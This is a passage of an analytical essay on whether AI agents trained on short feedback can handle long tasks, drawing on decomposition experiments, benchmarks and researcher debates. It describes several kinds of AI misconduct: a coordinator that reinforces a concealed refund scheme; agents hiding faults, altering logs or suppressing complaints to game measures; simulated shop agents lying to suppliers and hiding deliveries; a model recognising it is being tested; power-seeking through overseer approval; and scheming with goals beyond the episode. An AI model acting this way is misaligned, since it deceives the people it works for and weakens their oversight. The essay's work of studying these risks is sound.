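The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks can be done reliably with a practical amount of compute if the steps are small. Larger steps require far more compute. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves before the vote, with 1% of moves wrong, the compute needed would rise more than ten-thousandfold, because two agents would hardly ever agree on all 1,000.

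Meyerson and colleagues used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong and to contain the same errors. The system made all the moves without a mistake, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The researchers supplied the strategy, the size of each step and the format of the answers, to separate carrying out a plan from having the idea for it. The example meets all three conditions, because the correct move is also always clear from the position and the strategy, whereas no such rule gives the next move in running a shop. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way, or for which finding the split would take too much computation.

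MAKER involved no training, but it shows that a system can complete a very long task even if each of its agents is only good at single steps. A developer who trains agents on short feedback needs this to be true. MAKER doesn't show that such agents could work out what the steps are.

### Summarising a novel in pieces

Wu and colleagues trained a model on separately judged pieces of a long task. They wanted it to summarise whole novels, which averaged over 100,000 words, without the people who gave feedback having to read them. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, looking only at the text the model had received for that piece. Each piece was its own training episode, and no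 reward passed from one piece to another.

Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if people had needed to read the whole book. The skill also carried over to later parts of the task, since models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level.

The researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average. Whole-book summaries also scored well below summaries of individual pieces, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

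Some of the errors came from judging pieces separately. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A detective story is harder, since a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of chapter 30. The hardest case Wu and colleagues describe is a resentment that builds through many small remarks. Each remark is too minor to belong in a chapter summary, so the resentment never appears in the summary of the whole book, even if every chapter summary is good.

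More feedback on the combined summaries might have helped, but the researchers had difficulty training at the higher levels. Their final model, trained on every level, was noticeably worse than the one before it. They suspected this was partly due to the order of training and partly because the model kept receiving summaries unlike those it had trained on. The model was also from 2021 and could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A current model would avoid many of these mistakes because it could read far more of the book at once. That reduces the need to split the task when summarizing novels, but it doesn't help with running a shop, where the relevant facts don't exist yet.

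### When dividing the work makes it worse

Newer experiments compare single agents with teams of agents that divide the work. The most systematic comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had a coordinator, some let members talk to each other, some did both, and some only collected members' separate answers. Teams and single agents had the same tools and roughly the same total computation budget.

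| Kind of task | Change in average score, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Work at a command line | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides well because several agents can read different sources at the same time. With a coordinator, the average score rose from 35% to 63%. Crafting in Minecraft, by contrast, is sequential, because each step changes what the agent can do next. A single agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the work. Messages between them used computation that the third agent needed.

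Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The case for splitting up tasks could therefore weaken as models improve. But this is hard to separate from the effect of sequential tasks, because single agents scored 57% on the sequential crafting task and only 35% on financial analysis. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and some scores come from only 20 tasks per setting.

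The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also gives each member of a team less computation than the single agent. A developer who wants short tasks for safety might be willing to use more computation, though the amount rises with the size of the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built a web application together, and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the tokens per agent and the total rose.

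These experiments measure how much capability is lost when work is divided among finished models. That is only part of the capability lost to decomposition, because none of the experiments changed what the agents had trained on.

### Porting Bun to another programming language

A large software project from 2026 shows how far a long task can be divided under good conditions. Jarred Sumner, co-founder of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's Claude models to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the process. Sumner split the work into four parts and assigned 16 copies of Claude to each. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Two further reviews checked each change for faults before it went in.

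Nothing compiled when the copies finished. Sumner had told them not to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so nobody had checked whether the parts fitted together. Joining them produced about 1,600 compiler errors, which Claude took about 12 hours to fix. The parts had passed their reviews but didn't work together, though the compiler revealed this immediately and listed the errors.

The old version of Bun already defined what every part should do. Sumner could run the new version against a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks on the program's behaviour), which worked whatever language Bun was written in. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI tools closely, quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude change the workflow when something went wrong. So a person with deep knowledge of the program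 was in charge of dividing the work and kept revising the division.

Anthropic, which employs Sumner and sells Claude, presents the project as a model for other large migrations. Some independent evidence suggests that the result works. In July 2026, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his computer and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

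A shop owner has nothing like this test suite. The closest equivalent would be a simulator that could determine the same afternoon whether this year's plan works, and with that simulator there would be little need to split the task.

### Research that nobody has planned yet

Open-ended research lacks both the plan and the tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credits for running experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

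The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and reported the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

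The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, so lack of criticism was not the main problem. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text, although they needed to redesign the study. They could do the subtasks and had reasonable judgements of the whole, but they didn't use those judgements to divide the work differently.

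This evidence comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. The experiment didn't compare divided with undivided work, so it can't show that research is hard to divide. But it suggests that the agent is better at doing the pieces than at choosing them, and that a developer can't yet rely on it to divide an open-ended task well.

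### Barak, Christiano and the senior engineers

Even when a long task is divided well, judging the parts is still a problem. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, and Christiano debated this online in 2022, after Barak and Ben Edelman argued that long-range planning brings less advantage than people fear.

Barak used a software company as an example. Its leaders may care about profit in ten years, but they give their developers concrete targets. Somebody proposes a feature and names the measure it should improve, such as page loading speed. Others write the code, test it, release it to some users and check whether the measure improved. Barak expected a different AI system to do each of these jobs, with its own objective and its own training data. Managers wouldn't have to understand the code, because they could see whether the pages loaded faster. They would reject any proposal whose benefit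 depended on a long chain of moves and countermoves by competitors.

Christiano agreed that companies will probably divide work this way, and he was happy to assume that each system pursues a short-term, local measure, but he doubted that people could judge the results. A testing system that earns credit for finding serious problems has a reason to exaggerate them, and the system that wrote the code has a reason to call the tests misleading. He compared the managers to people who know nothing about software supervising senior engineers who are building Amazon and care only about looking good today. In his view, real companies get good results because experts earn trust over many years. A layperson could not settle an argument between two senior engineers, even if the engineers' jobs were divided into smaller ones.

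This objection is awkward for short feedback because the short horizon contributes to the problem. A human engineer who hides a fault today may lose their job when someone finds it next year, but an agent trained with a one-day horizon faces no such penalty. The developer could penalise the agent for faults found later, but that would lengthen the horizon.

The objection is more serious for some measures than for others. Page speed and the number of complaints are both easy to measure, but page speed is fairly hard to fake, while an agent can reduce complaints by hiding the complaint form. Barak pointed out that a system which optimises a learned measure too hard tends to find the cases where the measure is wrong, and he wouldn't simply set a code-writing system against a tester rewarded for each bug it finds. He took this as a reason to prefer concrete goals. Christiano was fairly optimistic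 that arrangements of mutually suspicious AI systems could work somewhat beyond human ability, but thought nobody knew how far. They disagree largely about how many important jobs have measures like page speed, and how large the gap in expertise will become.

### Who trains the part that divides the work?

Many tasks need a *coordinator*, an agent that decides what the subtasks are and who does them. Ought describes task decomposition as just another subtask, which the system can carry out itself. But then somebody has to judge the coordinator's work too, and how well the task was divided often becomes clear only when the whole task is finished.

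Suppose a coordinator writes monthly instructions for the agents that handle the shop's accounts, stock and sales. An overseer scores those agents each day on how well they follow their instructions, while the developer rewards the coordinator with the year-end profit. The coordinator assigns half of the refund scheme to the accounts agent in March and the other half to the sales agent in November. Together, the two instructions raise its reward by £495, as they did for the single agent. The accounts agent gets full marks for following what looks like a routine instruction about settings. Training still reinforces the refund scheme, even though all the agents doing the work have short feedback horizons, because the coordinator is rewarded for the year-end outcome.

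A developer can avoid this by fixing the division in advance, as Wu and colleagues and the MAKER experiment did. This is the safest choice, but it works only where people already know a good division. Letting agents vote on how to divide a task might extend the approach a little. In a preliminary experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, agents proposed ways to split the multiplication of large numbers, and other agents voted on the proposals. The results were promising, but multiplication has well-known methods, and a voter can easily recognise a correct one.

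Rewarding only the subtasks isn't enough. In the tool-use experiments described earlier, models trained only on individual calls lost the ability to order them sensibly. So the coordinator needs its own training signal, and the remaining candidate is the overseer's approval.

Approval is more practical here than for an undivided task. Judging a year of daily work at ten minutes a day takes 61 hours. A coordinator that issues one plan a month makes only 12 decisions a year, so an overseer could spend five hours on each in the same time. They could ask why refunds should appear late, and reject the instruction if nobody has a good answer. However, the value of these 12 decisions takes the longest to show, so it is also the hardest to forecast. Decomposition therefore concentrates the need for foresight in a few decisions and leaves the rest of the work to agents that can learn from quick feedback.

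Developers may not keep to this arrangement. Ought gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web. People chose the overall division into searching, extracting and answering, but the system learned which searches to make from people's ratings of its final answers. The part that directs the work was therefore trained on outcome feedback, though over a short task. Ought expects strong pressure to go further, because a developer who starts with meaningful parts can nearly always raise the overall score by adjusting them all to improve it. The parts will then gradually stop doing what their names suggest. This happened on a small scale in MONA's loan experiment, where the summaries began to carry hidden hints about nationality once the agent that wrote them received the reward for the later decision.

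Ought hoped that a process-based system might protect itself by having one component reject any change that made another component's role less clear. A commenter on Ought's essay asked why the system's operators would want that component when removing it would improve their results. The commenter suggested that parts might instead stay separate because many customers can share the cost of training them. A company that builds robot arms could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, but it would be cheaper to buy a general vision system and a general movement system and connect them.

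Likewise, a shop owner who rents a translation service can't retrain it on the shop's year-end profit, so the service's feedback horizon stays short whatever the owner prefers. But the coordinator has to know this particular business, and the owner has the strongest reason to train it on the results.

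## Do skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones?

The owner might not need to train a coordinator on year-end profit if the agent could learn to run a business from shorter tasks. Practice on one kind of task often improves performance on another, an effect researchers call *transfer*. A developer could train the agent on thousands of tasks that an overseer can judge within hours, such as writing code, checking accounts and negotiating by email, and then put it in charge of the shop for a year. With enough transfer, nobody would have to forecast December's results during training or divide up the year's work in advance.

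### Next words and moon landings

Language models already show some transfer from short tasks to long ones. In pre-training, a model gets immediate feedback on each token it predicts, yet Christiano has pointed out that these models understand processes that take far longer. A model can explain how a shop loses its reputation over several years, because people have written about shops that did.

A model's knowledge of how long processes unfold comes from text about other people's long experience. Knowing how a process unfolds is also different from being able to manage it. A model may be able to explain why businesses run out of cash but still let this happen to a business it manages.

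Carlsmith wrote that rewards for very long tasks are hard to train on because each result takes so long and there are so few of them. Byrnes replied that people went to the moon without training on moon landings, using the same kind of brain that people have had for millennia. He added that Carlsmith's reasoning would also "prove" that nobody could set out to make a billion dollars and succeed.

The moon landing shows that people can succeed at a long task they have never done before. It is weaker evidence that short-term feedback is enough, because the engineers had spent years on other projects and seen how those turned out. They also kept learning during the programme by fixing problems found in each test flight. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can learn during a task only from what it reads and the notes it keeps.

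### From single steps to long tasks

Small gains on single steps can produce large gains on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how many steps the agent can complete with success rate $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

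| Accuracy per step | Steps completed without error half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

A small gain in single-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. Training only on single steps could therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can do, provided its accuracy doesn't fall as the task goes on.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy does hold up, using existing models without further training. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words with a number attached to each. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models lasted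 longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

Accuracy fell partly because the models' input included their own earlier mistakes. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse when it contained some.

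Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect. Hiding the earlier turns reduced it in the other models without any training. MAKER, which solved the million-move puzzle, had similar protection because each agent saw only the current position and the previous move. So part of what goes wrong on long tasks can be remedied without waiting for late results.

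Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real work, where an agent also has to choose among many possible actions. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether skills from short tasks carry over to long ones, because the researchers did not control the length of the tasks each model was trained on.

### Chains of school mathematics problems

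In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did control the training. They trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on chains of school mathematics problems in which the answer to one problem is used in the next. In one example, a babysitter earns $10. In the second problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and the model has to work out how much more money a girl needs to buy it. The answer, $5, becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third problem. The model earned a reward only if its final answer was right.

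The table shows how often differently trained versions of the model solved chains of different lengths. The three training methods used equal amounts of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
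| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Chains growing from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Training on single problems barely helped with chains. A model that solves 86.8% of single problems should solve 75% of pairs if errors are independent, but this one solved 37%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains need a separate skill, such as keeping track of earlier results, and they include it in their formula as a factor $\sigma$. For a chain of two problems,

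$$P(\text{both right}) = p^2\sigma$$

The table implies a $\sigma$ of 0.51 for the original model, 0.49 after training on single problems and 0.79 after training on growing chains. Some of the shortfall may instead arise because numbers carried over from an earlier answer can make the next problem harder than its original version.

The skill carried over only weakly to chains longer than any in training. The model trained on chains of up to five problems solved 2% to 4% of chains of six to eight, which the original model almost never solved. The skill carried over better to other kinds of problems. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. On a set of logic puzzles, it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single problems reduced it to 12.4%. Accuracy on geometry problems, however, fell slightly.

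Training only on chains of five failed because the model hardly ever got one right and so had little to learn from. If a model initially gets each link right half the time, it completes a chain of ten about once in 1,024 attempts, but a model that has already mastered nine links succeeds about half the time. Motwani and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at full length, but only in proportion to length if the chains grow gradually. They also found that a mixture with fewer long chains and more short ones could do as well as an even mixture, though it needed more computation. That would help a developer who has few long examples.

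The reward for a chain comes after its last problem, so the feedback horizon grew with the chains. Only the model trained on single problems got feedback after every problem, and its improvement barely carried over to longer chains. This counts against the idea that short feedback horizons alone are enough, at least for a small model. The longer practice still took little time, though, because a chain of five school problems is very quick to complete and check.

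Long practice tasks are harder to create for the shop than for mathematics. A program can work out the right answer to any chain of mathematics problems. But a developer can't create a year of shop practice by joining 365 days from different shops, because a decision in March would have no effect on sales in December.

### A simulated year of business

Simulated businesses are closer to the shop. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran one simulated vending machine over roughly 2,000 messages. Every model had some runs that failed. Typically, the agent wrongly believed an order had arrived, then pursued something unrelated or gave up. Most failures came well after the model's memory had filled up, so they had little to do with it being full.

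Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the business to a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its machine and finds suppliers through internet searches and email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent's score is its final bank balance. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. The best models kept working at a steady rate all year, so the breakdowns of 2025 are no longer typical of the strongest agents.

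We can't tell from these scores whether skills carried over from short tasks to a year-long one without knowing what the models trained on. Their developers may have trained them on simulated businesses, with a reward at the end of the year. They could afford to do so. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol at $104, so 10,000 years would cost about $1 million. Suitable simulators are also becoming common. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates up to four online stores, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists others that simulate a supermarket and a cross-border shop.

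The benchmark may also reward doing short tasks well many times. Andon Labs attributes the best results to steady work and good purchase prices, and an agent could learn to bargain from exchanges of a few emails. It is less clear how much running a vending machine tests plans like Plan B, where the agent has to lose money for two months to earn more later.

Scores are also harder to interpret when a model recognises the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a simulation and remembered the paper describing the benchmark. It suspected a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and came 12th. A poor score like this may reflect what the model believed about the test more than its ability to run a business.

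Andon Labs also found that all three models in its September comparison deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were. This kind of lie works within a few messages, so daily feedback would reward it too. Grok 4.7's deception was more persistent, as it wrote a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries into its own notes. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

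### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known evidence that AI systems can do longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a task takes a person when the model completes half of such tasks. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

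A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, which can differ from how long the agent works and how long anyone waits for feedback. An agent might finish a ten-hour task in half an hour, and a program might check the result in seconds. The developer might also have trained the agent on many tasks of the same length, with a reward at the end of each. A rising time horizon therefore isn't enough to show that skill has carried over from short tasks to long ones.

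Sinha and colleagues cite METR's early finding that AI time horizons doubled every seven months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. But equal proportional increases don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

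In November 2026, METR extended its tests with new tasks, including much longer ones and some that depend on judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that exponential improvement continued in some areas but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

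These results suggest that skill carries over poorly from work that a program can check to work that it can't. This gap differs from the one between short and long tasks, since a philosophical argument can be short and still hard to score. But the two often occur together. For example, a choice of research direction is hard to judge, and it takes a long time to find out whether the choice was right.

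Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the gap to automatically scored tests, which favour clear-cut tasks. Staff may also give the models harder work as they improve, which would hold the figure down. Either way, success on a clear-cut ten-hour task doesn't guarantee success on a messy one.

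### Short-sighted training, far-sighted thinking

Short feedback horizons reduce capability less if agents learn to plan far ahead from short tasks, but they may also provide less of a safety benefit. In his debate with Shah, Ngo distinguished myopic training from *myopic cognition*, in which an agent considers only the near future when making decisions. Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, and thought it particularly unlikely to do so in generally intelligent systems. He also did not regard myopic cognition as a major benefit of myopic training.

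Approval can even teach an agent to look ahead. Suppose the overseer approves a large stock order in October because they expect strong sales at Christmas. An agent that predicts those sales will propose better orders and earn more approval, so training improves its foresight even though the feedback horizon is zero. A competitive agent needs this foresight, but it becomes dangerous if the agent also aims for something in the distant future that its owner doesn't want.

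Shah bases his case for myopic training on his view that an overseer's errors in approving actions rarely favour gaining power. Ngo doubted that this would hold if the approval were good enough to train a competitive agent. In his example, an agent that earns points for collecting berries has a reason to gain power and resources. If an overseer instead correctly predicts how many berries each action will bring and approves actions on that basis, the agent also learns to seek power. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove.

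Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, added that many separate approvals would have to fit together to produce a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't really separate, because the overseer bases them all on the same forecast.

In the shop example, the disagreement depends on what the overseer considers when judging the agent's requests. Suppose the agent asks for a line of credit, then a second bank account, and later control of the owner's email. Each would help the business run more smoothly, so an overseer who looks only at expected profit approves all three, while one who also considers how much control the agent will end up with can refuse. Shah's protection therefore works if the overseer cares about that control and notices that the requests are increasing it.

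### Goals that reach past the episode

An agent may also care about what happens after its last reward. Carlsmith calls this a *beyond-episode goal*. Such an agent might behave well in training only to keep its goal intact and gain power later, which he calls scheming. He considers two ways a developer might try to get an agent to handle long tasks, and how each affects this risk.

In the first approach, the developer trains on long episodes, say a month each. This doesn't directly push the agent to care about anything after the episode ends, because an agent that gives up reward this month for a later gain will score worse, unless it is deliberately playing along with training. Carlsmith notes that the same is true of five-minute episodes. He still suspects that longer episodes raise the risk somewhat, because the agent gets more practice at thinking about long-term consequences, though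 he admits that part of this intuition is hazy. Even an agent that wants only this month's reward has a month to seize control of the reward process.

With the second, the developer uses short episodes to produce an agent that pursues long-term results. Carlsmith's example is a company's profit over the next year. Instead of waiting for the accounts, the developer rewards actions that seem likely to raise the year's profit. This is close to training on approval. For the shop, at least three goals would fit such training:

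| Goal the agent might learn | How far ahead the goal reaches |
|---|---|
| Get this proposal approved | No further than the overseer's rating |
| Make as much profit as possible this year | To December |
| Make the shop as profitable as possible, for ever | No limit |

All three could lead to the same proposals, and so the same reward, as long as good proposals are the easiest way to win approval. The developer wants the second, which already extends far beyond the short training episode.

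Carlsmith gives two reasons to worry about this method. First, training can direct the agent's attention past the end of the episode, as far ahead as the overseer forecasts. Second, forecasts are vaguer than results. An overseer may be able to tell that an agent's plans will make the company successful in three years, but not whether they will also harm other people. Without waiting to see the results, training may not separate a good long-term goal from a bad one.

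He also gives a reason for optimism. If the overseer judges well and is hard to manipulate, an agent gains little by trying to influence the overseer instead of working on the business. Similarly, an employee with a very perceptive manager may do best in performance reviews by doing the job.

Choosing between short and long feedback therefore involves a safety trade-off, because year-long episodes can reinforce the refund scheme but also show more of what the agent's plans lead to. An agent that has learned foresight from other work and acquired a goal that extends to December might also think of the scheme on its own. The experiments described above measured what agents can do, so they don't show how often short training produces such goals.

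Carlsmith suggests that developers might avoid training for long-term goals by building agents from trained components and giving the finished system its goal when it is used. The components' training would not depend directly on whether the system achieved that goal. Such agents could still behave like schemers, though they would not count as schemers by his definition.

Byrnes expects developers to take a more direct route. He thinks an AI must have long-range goals to carry out long projects, and that wanting a person to press a reward button would be enough. In his example, the owner gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button after it has earned them $1 billion and they have spent a further year checking for misconduct. Nobody has to train the AI on episodes this long, because it already wants the reward and can plan how to get it. Byrnes expects this to work for business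 and science "right up until catastrophe". It would require much stronger transfer than Motwani and colleagues found in their small model, or than METR's judgement tasks suggest for current models. Christiano describes another route, in which developers accidentally select for long-term goals when they penalise misconduct discovered late.

Shah accepted that transfer limits his argument. He wrote that a developer who wants an agent to become more capable than its overseer is relying on transfer, and should not expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary reinforcement learning at producing the right kind of transfer. An agent could surpass its overseer by getting better at applying what it learned from short tasks, without any change in its feedback horizon.

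## How strong is the competitive pull toward longer feedback?

Skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones may give developers most of what they want without waiting for late results. Whether developers still adopt longer feedback depends on how much more they would gain from it. If an agent trained on results from months later runs a business much better, a developer who refuses to train that way will lose customers to one who does.

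An agent that works alone for a week may have trained only on attempts that lasted an hour. How long agents work is therefore weak evidence of how late a result could arrive and still affect their training reward.

### What a chaotic world does to planning

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the essay behind the 2022 debate described earlier, Barak and Edelman argue that long-range planning would give AI systems only a small advantage. They dispute the belief that in several key areas, only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful. If that belief were true, a company or country that used only short-term systems would be at a severe disadvantage.

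A short-term goal, in this argument, is a piece of work that people can evaluate by itself, such as a program that meets a specification or a bridge design that engineers can test before construction. A ten-year company strategy is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. The argument is about goals rather than training, but if systems with short-term goals can do nearly everything valuable, developers have little reason to train on late feedback.

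Barak and Edelman argue mainly that the world is hard to predict. Heavy computation greatly improves weather forecasts for the coming days or weeks, but further out the models that use it do hardly better than simple ones. They expect the same in business and politics. In an invented example, the share of the shop's future sales that anyone could predict halves every three months, and a person predicts 60% of that share while an AI system predicts 90%.

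| How far ahead | Predictable share | Person | AI system | AI system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 48% | 71% | 24 points |
| 3 months | 50% | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| 12 months | 6% | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

The AI system is just as skilled in the last row as in the first, but there is much less for it to predict.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI systems run the other entirely. An AI adviser can explain its suggestions in terms of something people measure, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. To beat the first firm, an AI chief executive would need strategies that nobody could explain so briefly. Barak and Edelman compare these to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which may be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm would have to follow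 such a strategy blindly for years, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to that.

A small lead can still be worth having if the decision is big enough. In the table, the AI system's lead a year ahead is about a thirteenth of its lead a month ahead, so the two are worth the same if the year-ahead decision matters about thirteen times more. Choosing which business to be in may well matter that much more than choosing next month's prices.

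Patience is also no less valuable when events are unpredictable. Suppose it costs the shop £1,000 in January to set up a second supplier. Each month there is a 5% chance that the main supplier fails to deliver, in which case the second supplier saves the shop £5,000. The expected saving is £250 a month, so on average the shop recovers its £1,000 in four months and is £2,000 ahead by the end of the year, without having to predict when the main supplier will fail. But an agent trained on one month's profit learns to skip the second supplier, because over one month it loses £750 on average.

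So the argument is strong against elaborate plans that depend on a chain of moves and countermoves, but weaker against investment, insurance and reputation, which were the main examples of what an agent loses when its feedback stops early. Chaos does make the benefits of these hard to learn, since the agent needs many shops or many years to distinguish them from noise.

### Swedish chief executives

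Barak and Edelman also offer some evidence from people, comparing the average scores of Swedish men in different occupations on the army's entrance examinations. The table gives some of their figures, in standard deviations above the average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
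| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayor | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Economist | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctor | +1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

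Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay. He pointed out that chief executives are still quite clever and that exams measure only some of the abilities that matter. He added that executives also rely on a huge amount of experience, and that companies don't choose them perfectly. He thought their high pay, above-average scores and success in moving between companies were, if anything, evidence that ability has a large effect on how a firm performs.

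The table gives him some support, because scores rise with company size. We would expect this if ability mattered more when the decisions were bigger, though large companies may simply have more applicants to choose from. Either way, the scores describe people who already had these jobs. They don't show how much better a company would do with a cleverer chief executive, let alone what would happen if an AI system had the job.

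A reader of the essay raised a different problem, that engineers and scientists need long-range plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but the outline's usefulness was not obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If this is typical of research, some of the technical work that Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at also has a long task length.

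Evidence since 2022 fits the expectation that AI would become a strong engineer before it became a strong strategist. In METR's newer tests, models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. But that gap could come from how developers train models, so it doesn't show that the world limits what a better planner could achieve. The simulated years of Vending-Bench don't settle this either, because a simulator is only as chaotic as its designers make it.

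Tests of AI forecasting bear on Barak and Edelman's argument only if they cover several time horizons. Barak and Edelman would expect an AI system to beat people at predicting next month's events. If its lead on the same kinds of questions stayed large at one year and at three, that would weaken their claim. It would support their claim if the system and the people both became no more accurate than a simple rule at those longer horizons.

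### Running the engineer's code

Christiano agreed that AI systems will probably have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined work. His main objection was that developers could be drawn toward longer feedback even if nobody wanted a long-range planner.

Suppose a business trains an AI system to write code for its website. It can evaluate the code and the system's explanation of its decisions without running the code, or it can run the code, monitor the servers and see what users say in the first hour. Christiano thought that running an engineer's code is extremely helpful in practice. Running it becomes more important as the engineer gets better, because the people in charge become less able to judge the engineer's decisions. A business that judged code without running it might therefore fall behind one that ran it, although both use feedback that arrives within an hour or so.

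He then described how an hour could turn into months:

1. The business rewards code that looks good in the first hour. This favours good code, but it also favours code that hides faults, alters logs or discourages complaints.
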